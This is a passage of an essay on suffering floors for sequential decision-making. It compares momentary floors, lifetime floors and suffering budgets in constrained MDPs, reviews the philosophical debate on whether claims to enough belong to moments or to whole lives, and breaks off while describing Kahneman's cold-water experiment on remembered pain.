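# Momentary and Lifetime Suffering Floors in Sequential Decision-Making

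## Welfare over time and the two kinds of floor

A suffering floor is a limit on how badly off a planner may leave any one person, whatever other people would gain. The planner may be a health service, a government department or an automated system. It chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again, and its overall aim is to maximize total welfare. Welfare is a number for how well someone's life is going during a period. It is positive when the period is good for that person and negative when it is bad, and the further below zero it is, the worse the suffering. The planner must rule out any option that breaches the floor before it compares the total welfare of the rest.

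A planner could instead give suffering a heavy weight in the total. If one unit of a person's suffering counts as much as 100 units of anyone else's gain, an action that puts someone at −8 subtracts 800 from the total, and the planner takes it if at least 801 other people gain one unit each. Raising the weight to 10,000 raises that number only to 80,001. With a floor at −4, the action is impermissible however many people benefit.

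Because welfare changes over time, a floor needs a time scale as well as a level. It can apply at every moment or over a life as a whole. Philosophers treat this choice as part of the "temporal subject" of justice, the term used in *Health(care) and the temporal subject*, a paper on allocating medical care.

### Having enough

The moral idea behind a floor comes from sufficientarianism, the view that justice requires everyone to have enough. Gosseries (2011), in *Sufficientarianism*, distinguishes this view from a concern with inequality as such and from the aim of making the worst-off person as well off as possible. Harry Frankfurt gave the classic statement of the view in a 1987 essay about money, where he argued that once everyone has enough, the remaining gaps between richer and poorer are "of no moral consequence".

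Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, divides sufficientarianism into three claims: the good in question has at least two ranges on one scale, there are reasons of principle to prioritize benefits in some ranges over benefits in others, and the lower range has priority. That priority can be weighted, so that large enough gains above the threshold outweigh gains below it. It can also be lexical, as it is for a suffering floor, so that benefits below the threshold come first no matter how large the rival benefits are or how many people would receive them.

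It therefore inherits the lexical version's main difficulty. Knight objects in *Enough Is Too Much* that giving sufficiency absolute priority demands more than justice allows. His objection concerns the size of the benefits forgone, the number of people who forgo them, responsibility and desert, and distribution above the threshold. If a million people must give up something large to move one person from −4.1 to −4, a floor at −4 still requires it. Sufficientarians can answer by balancing sufficiency against other aims, but the floor then becomes a weight again. Setting the floor so low that only severe suffering breaches it makes such cases less troubling but does not eliminate them.

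Lexical priority and a strict constraint also differ when nobody can reach the threshold. On the standard view, as Knight describes it, a planner should then bring people as close to the threshold as possible. A strict constraint does not rank the options that violate it, so a planner with no permitted option needs another rule.

### What a constraint adds to a weight

In simple cases, a welfare floor works much like extra weight on the people it protects. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study an AI system whose choices affect many people. Their planner maximises a weighted sum of individual welfares, α_1U_1 + α_2U_2 + …, while keeping each person n at or above a floor b_n. They prove that if at least one option meets every floor, the solution also maximises an ordinary weighted sum in which person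 n has the weight α_n + η_n. The extra weight η_n is zero for anyone who ends up strictly above the floor.

So a floor does work like a weight, but solving the problem determines the weight, η_n. If the gains available elsewhere grow, η_n rises enough to keep the person at the floor, whereas a weight that the designer fixes in advance stays the same.

Raising the floors lowers total welfare or at best leaves it unchanged, and each further rise of the same size lowers it by at least as much as the one before. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models. When the planner maximised total welfare, some people did worse than they would have under random choice. With floors, nobody fell below the chosen level, and mean welfare dropped further as the floors tightened, mostly because of a few people whose floors were binding.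 But the study averages each person's welfare over everything the system is asked, so a person could fare terribly on one question and still clear the floor. This makes it closer to a lifetime floor than to a momentary one.

The equivalence depends on that problem being linear. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example where it fails. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. Raising x lowers cos x and raises sin x, so the best permitted choice is exactly at the limit, x = arcsin ε. Suppose the limit is replaced by a fixed penalty c, and the task becomes minimising cos x + c·sin x. The solution is π/2 for any c below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0 for any c above 1, which leaves cos x at its maximum. At c = 1 the two ends tie, so no value of c produces the right answer. If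 sin x represents suffering and a falling cos x represents benefit to others, a fixed weight leads either to more suffering than the limit allows or to the loss of benefit that the limit would have permitted.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a stated limit improves accountability, because outsiders can check it and would notice if it were relaxed, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient can pass for routine tuning. They concede that a penalty may suit the problem better when the quantity has no clear threshold. Welfare seems to be such a quantity, since it is hard to believe that −4 is bearable and −4.1 is not. A designer who adopts a floor accepts that its height is somewhat arbitrary in return for a commitment that others can check.

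AI developers already use both trade-offs and fixed limits. Anthropic asks its AI model Claude to weigh most potential harms against benefits, but also gives it a few "hard constraints" that hold whatever anyone instructs, such as a refusal to help create biological weapons. Those constraints apply to kinds of action, whereas a suffering floor applies to what happens to a person, so it needs a way of describing a life over time.

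### Paths, floors and budgets

We divide a life into periods and write w_t for the person's welfare in period t. The sequence w_0, w_1, …, w_T is the person's welfare path.

A momentary floor at level f requires that welfare never fall below f in any period:

w_t ≥ f for every t.

A lifetime floor at level L requires that total welfare, good periods included, reach at least L:

w_0 + w_1 + … + w_T ≥ L.

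The suffering cost of a period is the amount by which welfare lies below zero, and zero if it does not:

c_t = max(0, −w_t).

A suffering budget B caps the sum of these costs over the life:

c_0 + c_1 + … + c_T ≤ B.

The lifetime floor and the budget both apply to a whole life, but good periods offset bad ones only under the lifetime floor. The budget limits total suffering, which good periods do not reduce. Suppose someone has two periods at −8 and then eight at +6. Their total welfare is 32, which is above a lifetime floor of 0, but their suffering adds up to 16, which exceeds a budget of 10. A life can also stay within the budget and fall below the floor. Ten periods at −1 add up to 10 in suffering, which just meets the budget, but total welfare is −10.

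### The planner's problem

Researchers usually describe step-by-step choice with a Markov decision process, or MDP, a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the standard form:

M = (S, A, P, r, γ).

In a medical case, S is the set of conditions a patient can be in and A is the set of treatments. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that treatment a moves the patient from condition s to condition s′. The planner maximises the sum of the reward r, which here is the welfare of everyone affected. The discount factor γ sets the weight given to future rewards. For now γ = 1, so every period counts the same.

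A history is the record of states and actions so far:

h_t = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, …, s_t).

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In its general form it gives the probability of each action in the light of the history:

π(a | h_t).

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) defines policies in this history-dependent way. A Markovian policy, π(a | s_t), depends only on the current state.

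A constraint shrinks the set of policies from which the planner may choose. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven common forms, and one of them caps the cost of every single step with probability one:

P_π[c_t ≤ ξ] = 1 for every t.

With suffering as the cost and ξ = 4, this is a momentary floor at −4. Another of their forms caps the sum of the costs, again with probability one, and without discounting that is a suffering budget. Wachi and colleagues assume throughout that costs are never negative, so good periods cannot cancel bad ones. A lifetime floor needs a quantity that can be positive or negative. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) describes a constrained MDP that allows such a quantity. The planner maximises one reward while the totals of other rewards must reach set thresholds,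 though the thresholds apply to expected totals.

When an agent makes choices over time, fixed weights can fail even in tiny problems. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that moves between three places, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of R1 and R2, and otherwise as much time as possible at R0. It can achieve this by tossing a fair coin at each place to choose between the two available moves.

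Suppose weights replace the requirements, so that the agent earns one point for each visit to R0 and a fixed number of points for each visit to R1 or R2, which may differ between the two. If R1 earns more than R2, the best policy stops visiting R2. If R1 and R2 earn the same and more than R0, the agent has no reason to return to R0. If they earn the same and less than R0, the agent returns to R0 every other step, which leaves half its time for R1 and R2 together when they need two thirds. If all three earn the same, every policy ties, including policies that never visit R2. No set of weights therefore ensures the required behaviour. Szepesvári's general explanation is that an MDP with a single reward always has a best policy that is deterministic, while in some constrained problems every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is inferior.

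Standard theories of rational choice assume that, given a best, a middling and a worst outcome, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middling one. Bowling and colleagues point out that a constrained MDP may have no such break-even gamble, because any chance of a forbidden outcome can make the whole gamble forbidden. A planner that must keep a floor with certainty will therefore reject a gamble with even a one-in-a-billion risk of breaching it. Defenders of floors may regard this strictness as the purpose of a floor, while critics may see it as a reason to drop the demand for certainty.

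### Four lives of ten periods

Four welfare paths, each ten periods long, show how the tests differ. "Steady" is +2 throughout. "Early operation" is −8 in the first period and +6 in the nine that follow. "Chronic" is −3 throughout. "Late agony" is +6 for nine periods and −8 in the last. The momentary floor is f = −4, the lifetime floor L = 0 and the suffering budget B = 10.

| Path | Lowest period | Total welfare | Total suffering | Momentary floor (f = −4) | Lifetime floor (L = 0) | Suffering budget (B = 10) |
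|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | +2 | 20 | 0 | passes | passes | passes |
| Early operation | −8 | 46 | 8 | fails | passes | passes |
| Chronic | −3 | −30 | 30 | passes | fails | fails |
| Late agony | −8 | 46 | 8 | fails | passes | passes |

No period in chronic is bad enough to reach the momentary floor, yet chronic contains almost four times as much suffering as early operation and nothing good. Early operation and late agony have more than twice the total welfare of steady, but they fail the momentary floor because of a single period. Meeting one kind of floor therefore doesn't guarantee meeting the other. Early operation and late agony also get the same result on all three tests, because they contain the same numbers and none of the tests depends on their order.

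Each test also gives some protection of the other kind, but it is much weaker. Ten periods at −4 or better cannot total less than −40, and this bound falls as the life gets longer. A budget of 10 rules out any single period below −10. The lifetime floor protects single periods least. If the best possible period is +6, nine of them can offset a period at −54.

The tests can also conflict. Suppose a patient's only options are early operation and chronic. The momentary floor permits only chronic, while the lifetime floor and the budget each permit only early operation. A planner bound by the momentary floor and either of the other tests has no permitted option.

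Arithmetic alone doesn't determine which test should take priority. The choice depends on whether someone in agony has a claim against the planner at that moment, regardless of the rest of their life, or whether the claim belongs to the life as a whole. It also depends on whether ten periods at −3 are worse than one at −8, as addition implies, and whether it matters that the operation may cause the good periods after it, while the late agony leads to nothing. Another question is whether a floor must hold in every possible life or only on average. The practical questions include how a planner can be sure today that it won't have to breach a floor tomorrow, how much of the past it must remember, whether the verdicts change when later periods count for less, and whether a planner could pass every test and still fail the person the floor was meant to protect.

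## Whether the claim to a floor belongs to moments or to a whole life

Someone in agony may have a claim on the planner because of how badly off they are at that moment, or only because of what the agony does to their life as a whole. Most moral and political philosophers hold the second view, and many simply assume it. *Equality of when?* (Galanis and Veneziani, 2017) quotes, as typical of the field, Thomas Nagel's line that egalitarian principles apply to the quality of people's lives "from birth to death". Gosseries (2023) calls the view "lifetimism" in *Complete Life Equality, Sufficiency And Efficiency*. He finds one version plausible, in which reducing inequality between whole lives takes precedence over reducing inequality during any one period whenever the two conflict.

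Most of this debate concerns equality. Its arguments apply only partly to floors, because equality depends on comparisons between people and a floor does not.

### The case for whole lives

The political philosopher Juliana Bidadanure lists four reasons for treating the lifetime as the natural unit of fairness. Ben Davies sets out to answer them in *Health(care) and the temporal subject*.

The best argument for a lifetime floor is that trade-offs within a life seem acceptable in a way that trade-offs between lives do not. A student who works through a miserable year for a better career gets the benefit as well as the misery, but if a planner makes one person miserable to improve another's career, the benefit goes to someone else. *Can Egalitarians Justify Spending More on the Elderly?* (Bou-Habib, 2023) attributes the difference to compensation, since it can be reasonable to choose a smaller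 harm at one time together with a larger benefit at another over having neither. In early operation, one period at −8 comes with nine at +6, and a reasonable person might well accept that combination.

However, benefits can compensate for harms even if the total is not all that counts. Temkin (2009) argues in *Aggregation within lives* that limits on adding up harms and benefits sometimes apply within a life as well as between lives. Dennis McKerlie makes the related point in *Dimensions of Equality* (2001) that prudence may require equal concern for every part of a life without requiring the largest possible total. So someone can care about their whole life and still deny that enough mild pleasure would make up for torture.

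Shorter periods also look arbitrary. A life has a natural beginning and end, but there is no obvious reason to assess justice over a decade rather than a year or a month, and the length chosen can change the verdict.

Responsibility and compensation also seem to need a long view, because a gap between people at one moment doesn't show the choices that came before it or the compensation that came after. In *Justice Across Ages* (2023), a reply to critics of her book of the same name, Bidadanure explains that a gap may be fair if it results from people's earlier choices. A gap that comes from bad luck may be unfair, but later compensation can put it right.

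The remaining, metaphysical reason is that the same person lives the whole life. Derek Parfit challenged the importance of this fact by arguing that personal identity consists only in psychological connections. If few such connections link a woman at 80 to herself at 20, her happiness at 20 may do less to make up for misery at 80. McKerlie warns in *Priority and Time* (1997) that this argument also weakens the unity of a person at a single time, and could leave us judging harms and benefits by size alone, as utilitarians do.

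Davies accepts that one person lives the whole life and argues, without relying on Parfit, that this person sees it from two perspectives. People make plans and sacrifices, which make sense only over time. They also care about pain because of how it feels now, regardless of its effect on the rest of their life. The same person can therefore have claims based on single moments and claims based on a whole life.

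### Lives that take turns

McKerlie's best-known case against the whole-life view is a city block with a condominium complex and a retirement home. The people in the condominiums are middle-aged, affluent and happy. The retirement home is old and overcrowded, and its residents have adequate medical care but little dignity or happiness. They used to live as their neighbours do now, and their neighbours will end up in a home like theirs. Everyone's life is equally good overall, so someone who cares only about equality between whole lives has no grounds to object. A lifetime floor wouldn't rule out this arrangement either. In an extreme version of the case, everyone lives the late agony path, with nine periods at +6 and a last one at −8, and everyone meets the lifetime floor with a total of 46.

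In the related "changing places" cases, people of the same age swap positions. McKerlie imagines two groups that take turns exploiting and dominating each other. Larry Temkin's version, which Kappel (1997) quotes in *Equality, Priority, and Time*, has two men named after the biblical Job. Job1 is healthy, rich and loved. Job2 is a sick beggar who has lost his family and sleeps in the streets. After forty years they swap, and their lives turn out equally good overall.

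Such cases led McKerlie and Temkin to distinguish three ways of measuring equality over time. Galanis and Veneziani define them by dividing each life into stages of equal length:

- Complete lives: everyone has the same total.
- Corresponding segments: everyone has the same welfare at the same stage of life, so that one person's old age matches another's.
- Simultaneous segments: everyone alive on a given date has the same welfare on that date, whatever their age.

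The table applies the three measures to lives with two stages.

| Case | Complete lives | Corresponding segments | Simultaneous segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal city: everyone has 10 when young and 0 when old, and generations overlap | equal | equal | unequal |
| Changing places: of two people born together, one has 10 then 0 and the other 0 then 10 | equal | unequal | unequal |
| Fixed places: of two people born together, one has 10 in both stages and the other 0 in both | unequal | unequal | unequal |
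| Shared misery: everyone has −8 in every stage | equal | equal | equal |

The unequal city is a problem only on the simultaneous segments view. But that view shares a fault with the corresponding segments view. In both changing places and fixed places, the two people are 10 apart at each stage. Galanis and Veneziani point out that, on many reasonable measures, the two cases are therefore equally unequal on both views, although one person gets everything in fixed places. Temkin concluded that no single view is satisfactory, because each looks right in some cases and wrong in others.

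Galanis and Veneziani reply that a view can describe the right goal even if it is a poor measure of existing inequality, and they argue that the corresponding segments view does. They also model an economy in which young and old people live at the same time. In this model, making the worst-off people as well off as possible leads to equality between complete lives and between corresponding segments, but not between simultaneous segments.

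Lippert-Rasmussen proposes another measure in *Measuring the disvalue of inequality over time* (2003). It compares one person's best segment with the other's best, second best with second best, and so on. The order of the segments makes no difference, so early operation and late agony are equal by this measure. Galanis and Veneziani find its moral basis unclear.

The shared misery row matters most for a floor. A world in which everyone is at −8 in every period is acceptable by all three measures, so equality at each moment doesn't prevent suffering. A defender of floors therefore needs to find something wrong with the retirement home besides inequality.

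### Priority without segments

*Priority and Time* supplies a candidate. On the priority view, a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off the person who receives it. McKerlie applies this to whole lives and also to particular times. In the time-specific version, the value of a benefit depends on how badly the person's life is going when the benefit arrives. One way to write this is to pass the welfare of each period through a function g and add up the results:

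value = g(w_0) + g(w_1) + … + g(w_T),

where g is steeper at low levels of welfare than at high ones. Lifting someone from −8 to −7 then adds more value than lifting anyone from +5 to +6.

Equality is a relation between people, so an egalitarian who cares about parts of lives has to decide which part of one life to compare with which part of another. Priority does not require this matching because, as McKerlie explains, the quality of people's lives during any two periods is enough to settle which period has priority, even if the periods are not simultaneous and do not come at the same age. In *Dimensions of Equality* he argues that priority works the same way between two periods of a single life.

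Time-specific priority also does not favour whoever is suffering now. McKerlie holds that the view requires saving resources to relieve one person's greater pain in the future rather than using them to relieve another person's lesser suffering today. A planner that follows him gives agony in period 9 the same weight in period 0 as it will when period 9 arrives.

Still, this is a weight, not a floor. Suppose that g leaves good periods as they are and multiplies suffering by k. Early operation is then worth 54 − 8k and steady operation is worth 20, so the planner prefers early operation only if k is less than 4.25. For any fixed k, enough extra happiness in the later periods would make the planner prefer early operation again.

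McKerlie also considers a narrower principle that gives priority to needs, and in particular to the relief of intense suffering. Suppose a planner has one dose of painkiller for two patients. The first is in more pain, but the second has a worse life at present, all things considered. Time-specific priority seems to favour the second patient, while priority for suffering can favour the first. A floor on w_t resembles time-specific priority because w_t measures how well someone's life is going overall. A person in severe pain could therefore stay above the floor if the rest of their life is going very well. If the floor is meant to prevent agony in particular, the planner has to measure suffering separately.

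Kappel uses priority to reinterpret the original cases. He thinks that, if we take them seriously, they give us reason to stop explaining our concern in terms of equality at all, rather than to add equality at each time to lifetime equality. Part of his case is the levelling-down objection. Applied to the city block, the objection is that if inequality at a time is bad in itself, making the condominiums as grim as the retirement home would be an improvement in one respect, even though it would help nobody. Someone who objects to the city because the residents of the home are badly off avoids this problem.

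Kappel goes further and doubts that priority should apply to lifetimes. He cites cases in which we would help the person who is suffering most now rather than the person who has suffered most in her life so far. McKerlie answers that these cases show only that priority applies to particular times as well as to lifetimes. If a planner can save either a 20-year-old or a 60-year-old, the younger person surely has some special claim, and any priority that explains this claim must apply to lifetimes.

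Kappel admits that one could keep lifetime equality and add a separate concern for relieving suffering. His only general objection is that a single priority view might be simpler, which is a weak objection if the two concerns are distinct.

Kappel also discusses a view on which the planner should do most for whoever will be worse off from now on. Unlike the floors and the budget, this view can distinguish early operation from late agony. After the first period, the patient who had the operation has 54 units of welfare to come, while someone on the late agony path who has lived nine good periods has −8. But Kappel notes that this view may be hard to turn into policy, because the planner's aims keep changing.

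### Dignity and domination

Bidadanure and Lippert-Rasmussen keep the lifetime as the unit of fair distribution and explain our reaction to the city block differently. Lippert-Rasmussen notices that McKerlie describes the elderly residents as lacking "dignity" and compares their situation to racial injustice, so our reaction may concern something other than how much each group has. Bidadanure appeals to relational equality, the idea that people should be able to live together as equals, without some dominating, excluding or looking down on others. The old people live apart from the affluent young, which easily leads to lower status and less respect. One group's domination of another also isn't offset when they later trade places.

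The relational account seems right about the two groups that take turns exploiting each other, but it is less convincing about suffering. Bou-Habib imagines elderly people who have a painful illness but are neither poor nor segregated. Nobody would dismiss their claim to help just because their social standing is intact. Davies adds that the relational account depends on the value it is supposed to replace, since leaving someone in severe pain expresses disrespect only because the pain is in itself bad for that person.

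### Adali and Bilal

Davies describes a case that involves no segregation or domination. Adali and Bilal are born at the same time, and each lives for eighty years. Davies measures their health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in full health as 1 and death as 0. Adali has a chronic condition that keeps her at 0.2 a year until she is forty, when a treatment raises her to 0.8. Bilal is in full health until forty, when an accident leaves him at 0.1.

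| | First forty years | Second forty years | Whole life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adali | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Bilal | 40 | 4 | 44 |

Adali is worse off over her whole life. Lifetime equality and lifetime priority therefore both favour her, and if Bilal's life is below some lifetime threshold, hers is further below it. Suppose a planner can help only one of them when they are forty. The planner could make their lives equal by raising Adali from 0.8 to 0.9 for the rest of her life, which adds four QALYs, while Bilal stays at 0.1. On a pure lifetime view, the forty years of extreme ill health ahead of Bilal give the planner no reason to help him first.

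Davies says only that Bilal has some claim to priority because of what the second half of his life will be like, not that Bilal should win. This premise is modest and hard to deny, which is the strength of the argument. Since every lifetime consideration favours Adali, Bilal's claim must come from somewhere else. Davies concludes only that some claims belong to times, and that they may lose to other claims.

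The example compares forty-year periods, so Davies needs a further argument to reach moments. He argues that the charge of arbitrariness applies to longer periods instead. Suppose Adali does slightly worse than Bilal between 41 and 60, but does so well in her last twenty years that she comes out much better over the whole second half of life. The forty-year figure doesn't show that she did worse for the first twenty years. A twenty-year or even a one-year figure might not show similar differences within it, but a moment contains no shorter periods. Following McKerlie, Davies concludes that if the unit has to be shorter than a life, the moment is the only choice that isn't arbitrary.

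A planner that records welfare in periods can only approximate a momentary floor. Suppose its periods are weeks and someone has one day at −15 and six at −1. The week averages −3, which passes a floor at −4 despite the day at −15.

Equality is awkward to apply at every moment. An operation that relieves long-term pain may cause pain for a while. If two people need such operations, equality at every moment would require hospitals to schedule the operations so that both patients suffer at the same time. Davies calls this "unnecessarily fussy". A threshold avoids the problem because whether one patient has enough doesn't depend on how anyone else is doing.

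Davies also prefers a threshold because some claims can be satisfied, a point he takes from Liam Shields. Someone in severe pain has a claim to pain relief, which is met once the pain is no longer severe. The person may still want other things but needs different reasons to ask for them. Davies therefore defends "momentary sufficientarianism", on which people have much stronger claims to help that would prevent or end a fall below the threshold. The strength of the claim jumps at the threshold instead of rising smoothly as it does under priority.

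This also answers the worry about responsibility, because on this view a person's history matters only above the threshold. Someone who spends too much on concert tickets and is slightly unwell as a result may have to live with it. Someone who crashes a motorbike without a helmet and is close to death has fallen below the threshold, and is owed help whoever was at fault.

### Where the threshold lies and how long a breach must last

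Davies suggests tolerability as the threshold, rather than contentment. Frankfurt had tied having enough money to being content with it, but discontent is far too common to trigger an urgent claim on others. Davies treats finding one's situation intolerable as an attitude towards the situation, distinct from the distress it causes. He argues that a small increase can turn pain someone can just about bear into pain they can't.

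That partly answers the complaint that nothing important separates −4 from −4.1. The difference is important if the person can bear one and not the other. But then f isn't a single number, because two people at −4 may differ in what they can bear, and so may one person at different times. A designer who sets one floor for everyone therefore loses some of the justification that tolerability offered.

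The hardest case for the view is a person Davies calls S, who is very well off all her life except for one moment of intense agony. Critics may say that the agony is too minor to concern justice. Davies replies that S has a stronger claim to help with respect to that moment, though not an unlimited one. A longer agony contains more moments and so matters more. Only avoidable suffering counts as unjust, and a moment below the threshold gives S no right to compensation afterwards. Practical limits may mean that planners usually ignore such brief agonies. Anyone who rejects even this limited claim has to say that there is no reason of justice to prevent a foreseeable moment of terrible suffering, and Davies thinks that position is the one that needs defending.

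Davies is persuasive about S, but his argument relies on the claim being defeasible, meaning that other claims can outweigh it. A momentary floor in a planner rules out early operation whatever else is at stake, and his argument does not justify that. A hard constraint needs a further argument, either that nothing else may outweigh the claim or that a planner will do better by treating it as absolute than by judging each case.

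Bou-Habib comes closer to such an argument. He complains that both McKerlie's priority and a threshold that applies at every time look ad hoc, since they fit our intuitions without explaining them. To explain them, he gives three reasons to help a person that hold however good the rest of her life is. The first is that suffering is bad whoever has it. When we see a stranger in excruciating pain, we don't first ask how happy her childhood was. The second is that dignity requires that people be able to exercise their capacity for autonomy at all times. The third is that neglect expresses indifference. A patient with advanced Alzheimer's disease should have clean clothes and a clean room even if she would never notice, because leaving her without them would treat her as though she no longer mattered.

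On his view, the state may plan prudently across people's lives only after it has met these demands. This gives suffering the kind of priority a floor requires, but only over efficient planning within lives. It does not establish that one person's agony outranks any amount of benefit to other people.

In earlier work, Gosseries defended "continuous sufficiency", the view that people should have enough throughout their lives and not merely over their lives as a whole. He connected the idea with human dignity, but said explicitly that it would not be concerned with whether people can meet their basic needs "every second". This is easier to accept than Davies's view, since few people think a bad minute is an injustice. But it again raises the question of how long is too long, and Gosseries gives no length. Late agony might meet or violate this standard depending on whether a period lasts an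 hour or a year. Davies avoids the arbitrary cut-off by counting every moment but giving brief ones little weight.

Gosseries (2023) accepts a basic threshold that applies throughout life, even where meeting it makes lifetimes less equal, but he resists Bidadanure's proposal to add a higher one. Harb (2023) describes that proposal as a guarantee that people can always meet their basic needs and always have a reasonable set of opportunities for their age. Gosseries worries that the large transfers needed to keep everyone above a high threshold at every age would make it harder for those who pay for them to follow their own plans. People's plans spread opportunities over the years very differently, as when one person wants to become a professional footballer and another wants to spend a lifetime planting slow-growing trees. He suggests "revisability" instead, which would give people the means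 to start again at intervals if their idea of a good life changes. Jecker (2023), by contrast, objects that Bidadanure's standard is too weak to protect people from humiliating lives.

Davies, Bou-Habib, Gosseries and Bidadanure all accept some basic threshold that applies throughout life, although they reach it from different starting points. The threshold they agree on is low, and their agreement does not settle how much priority it should have. Gosseries deliberately sets that question aside for cases where meeting the threshold burdens others.

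### Prudence and misery in old age

Norman Daniels tried to protect people at every age without a separate principle for moments. He pointed out that the young become old, so the young and the old are not separate groups of people. On his "prudential lifespan account", we should imagine people who have a fair share of resources for a whole life, don't know how old they are, and must divide the share between the stages of life. They have to assume that they will live through every stage and accept the results. Society owes the old whatever these people would prudently set aside for old age.

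McKerlie and Jecker object that prudent people might set aside very little for extreme old age, since many of them won't reach it and money often does more good earlier. Bou-Habib gives the example of care for advanced Alzheimer's disease, which is expensive and may do little for the patient's well-being. The problem is starker in the four paths, where late agony has a total of 46 and steady has 20, so someone who wants the best life overall would choose late agony.

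Bidadanure defends Daniels by arguing that it would be imprudent to leave any stage of life without enough to live decently. Davies replies that this saves the account only by adding a threshold at each time. He notes that Daniels himself came to see how hard it is to define prudence so that it rules out accepting hardship at one stage for a better life overall. Some people would even accept a worse life overall to have a better youth. Prudence can recommend a floor, but it will also recommend breaking the floor when the gain is large enough. Gosseries goes further and argues that this kind of prudence amounts to efficiency across the lifespan, so we may as well call it efficiency.

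### Combining the two claims

Most participants now accept claims of both kinds, so they need a way to combine them. McKerlie would balance the two but, as Bou-Habib points out, gives no rule for doing so. *Priority and Time* sketches a merged version. The planner first values each period with extra weight for bad ones, adds up those values for each person, and then gives extra weight to people whose lifetime totals are low. This makes the two concerns comparable, but it also allows any loss to be traded against gains elsewhere, so there is no longer a floor.

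Davies considers giving one kind of claim absolute priority. If lifetime equality comes first, the planner can never act on momentary claims. While lives are unequal, the planner must equalise them, and once they are equal, helping anyone through a bad moment would make them unequal again. A lifetime floor does not create this difficulty in the same way, because once everyone's total is at least 0, the planner can help people through bad moments as long as nobody's total falls below 0 as a result.

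A view that puts momentary claims first has trouble with early death. Suppose an 8-year-old and an 80-year-old will both die without treatment and the planner can save only one. Their momentary claims are equal, and Davies thinks that a planner who cannot look beyond those claims would have to choose at random. Most people would say this leaves out something important. A floor on w_t misses even more, because someone who dies painlessly at 8 never has a period below −4. Lifetime totals do reflect the loss, but only as missing welfare. Manuel Sá Valente argues more generally in *Longevity and Age-Group Justice* (2023) that a theory of justice between young and old must also address what is owed to people who will never be old.

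Tie-breaking is a gentler approach, in which the planner considers lifetime claims only when momentary claims are equal. The 8-year-old then gets the treatment. Painkillers go to the patient who is in most pain now, even if another patient has suffered more over the years. This matches common opinion quite well. But in life-or-death cases the momentary claims are always equal, so lifetime claims would decide and older patients would lose every time. Davies fears this would give them too little protection.

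He therefore considers a weighted lottery. If two patients with equal claims should each have a 50 per cent chance of treatment, then when their momentary claims are equal but their lifetime claims are not, the patient with the stronger lifetime claim might have, say, a 70 per cent chance and the other 30 per cent, so that neither claim is ignored. The scheme would be cumbersome in an emergency, though, and officials would have to find out how well each patient's life had gone. Davies worries that such questions could be humiliating. A lottery also conflicts with the purpose of a floor, because the loser is still in agony despite having had a fair chance.

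Davies ends up favouring decisions about budgets over decisions about individual patients. A health service could spend more than the number of patients would justify on conditions that mainly affect people whose lives tend to go badly, without abandoning treatment for anyone else. This is less accurate than judging each patient, since some people in a favoured group will have had good lives, but the service would not have to interview anyone about their past. It is probably the most workable of his schemes for a health service. However, it cannot serve as a suffering floor, because funding a group does not guarantee anything to each member.

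Davies designed these schemes for conflicts between people such as Adali and Bilal. In the choice between early operation and chronic, a single patient has both the claim not to be at −8 in the first period and the claim not to have a life that totals −30. It would be absurd to hold a lottery between them. Absolute priority still selects chronic if moments come first and early operation if the lifetime does. On Davies's own, more flexible view, a claim that can be outweighed may give way to another claim of the same person. Whether it should do so here may depend on facts that the totals leave out, such as whether the patient agrees to the operation and whether the pain makes the later good periods possible.

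## How intensity, duration and repetition of suffering are added up

A lifetime limit requires a rule for combining many moments into one number. Jeremy Bentham proposed the simplest rule, which is to multiply the intensity of each pain by how long it lasts and add up the results. A pain that is eight times as intense as another and lasts twice as long is sixteen times as bad. The suffering cost c_t follows this rule, so two periods at −4 use up as much of a budget as one at −8.

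Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) illustrate the rule with a course of painful daily injections. If nine injections are worse than seven by exactly the pain of two injections, then the pain of the whole course is the sum of the pain of each injection.

The rule assumes a ratio scale, on which −8 is twice as bad as −4. If we knew only the order of the levels, we could relabel −8 as −40 without contradicting anything we knew. Early operation would then contain 40 units of suffering instead of 8, more than the 30 in chronic, and the ranking of the two lives would flip although neither life had changed. Psychologists have built ratio scales for mild and moderate pain. Agony is harder to measure because ethics committees would not let researchers inflict it. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood doubted that even one kind of pain has such a scale. As a hand moves towards a fire, the heat soothes, then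 excites, then torments, and he thought that each step was a difference in kind as well as in degree.

Adding up also assumes separability, which means that a moment's contribution to the total does not depend on the moments around it. Pain can become unbearable because it never lets up, and people in health surveys sometimes accept a severe condition for a month but not for ten years, which seems to contradict this assumption. A defender of the sum can answer that if the hundredth hour of toothache feels worse than the first, its c_t should be higher. Separability then holds, provided that the planner measures each hour as the person feels it instead of multiplying the first hour by a hundred.

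### Experienced and remembered suffering

Planners often ask people afterwards how bad something was. These answers measure remembered suffering, which can differ a good deal from experienced suffering, the pain a person feels from moment to moment.

When people judged series of discomfort ratings that supposedly came from someone else, they rated 2-5-8-4 as much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, even though the longer series is the shorter one plus five more minutes of discomfort. This violates temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding pain to the end of an episode should make the episode worse. *Combining Experiences Over Time* points out that much psychological research takes something like this principle for granted.

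Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether people would make the same mistake about their own pain. In one trial, each of 32 male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the other, he did the same with his other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most students still found unpleasant. The experimenters varied the order of the trials and which hand was used in each. They then told the students to expect a third trial and let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

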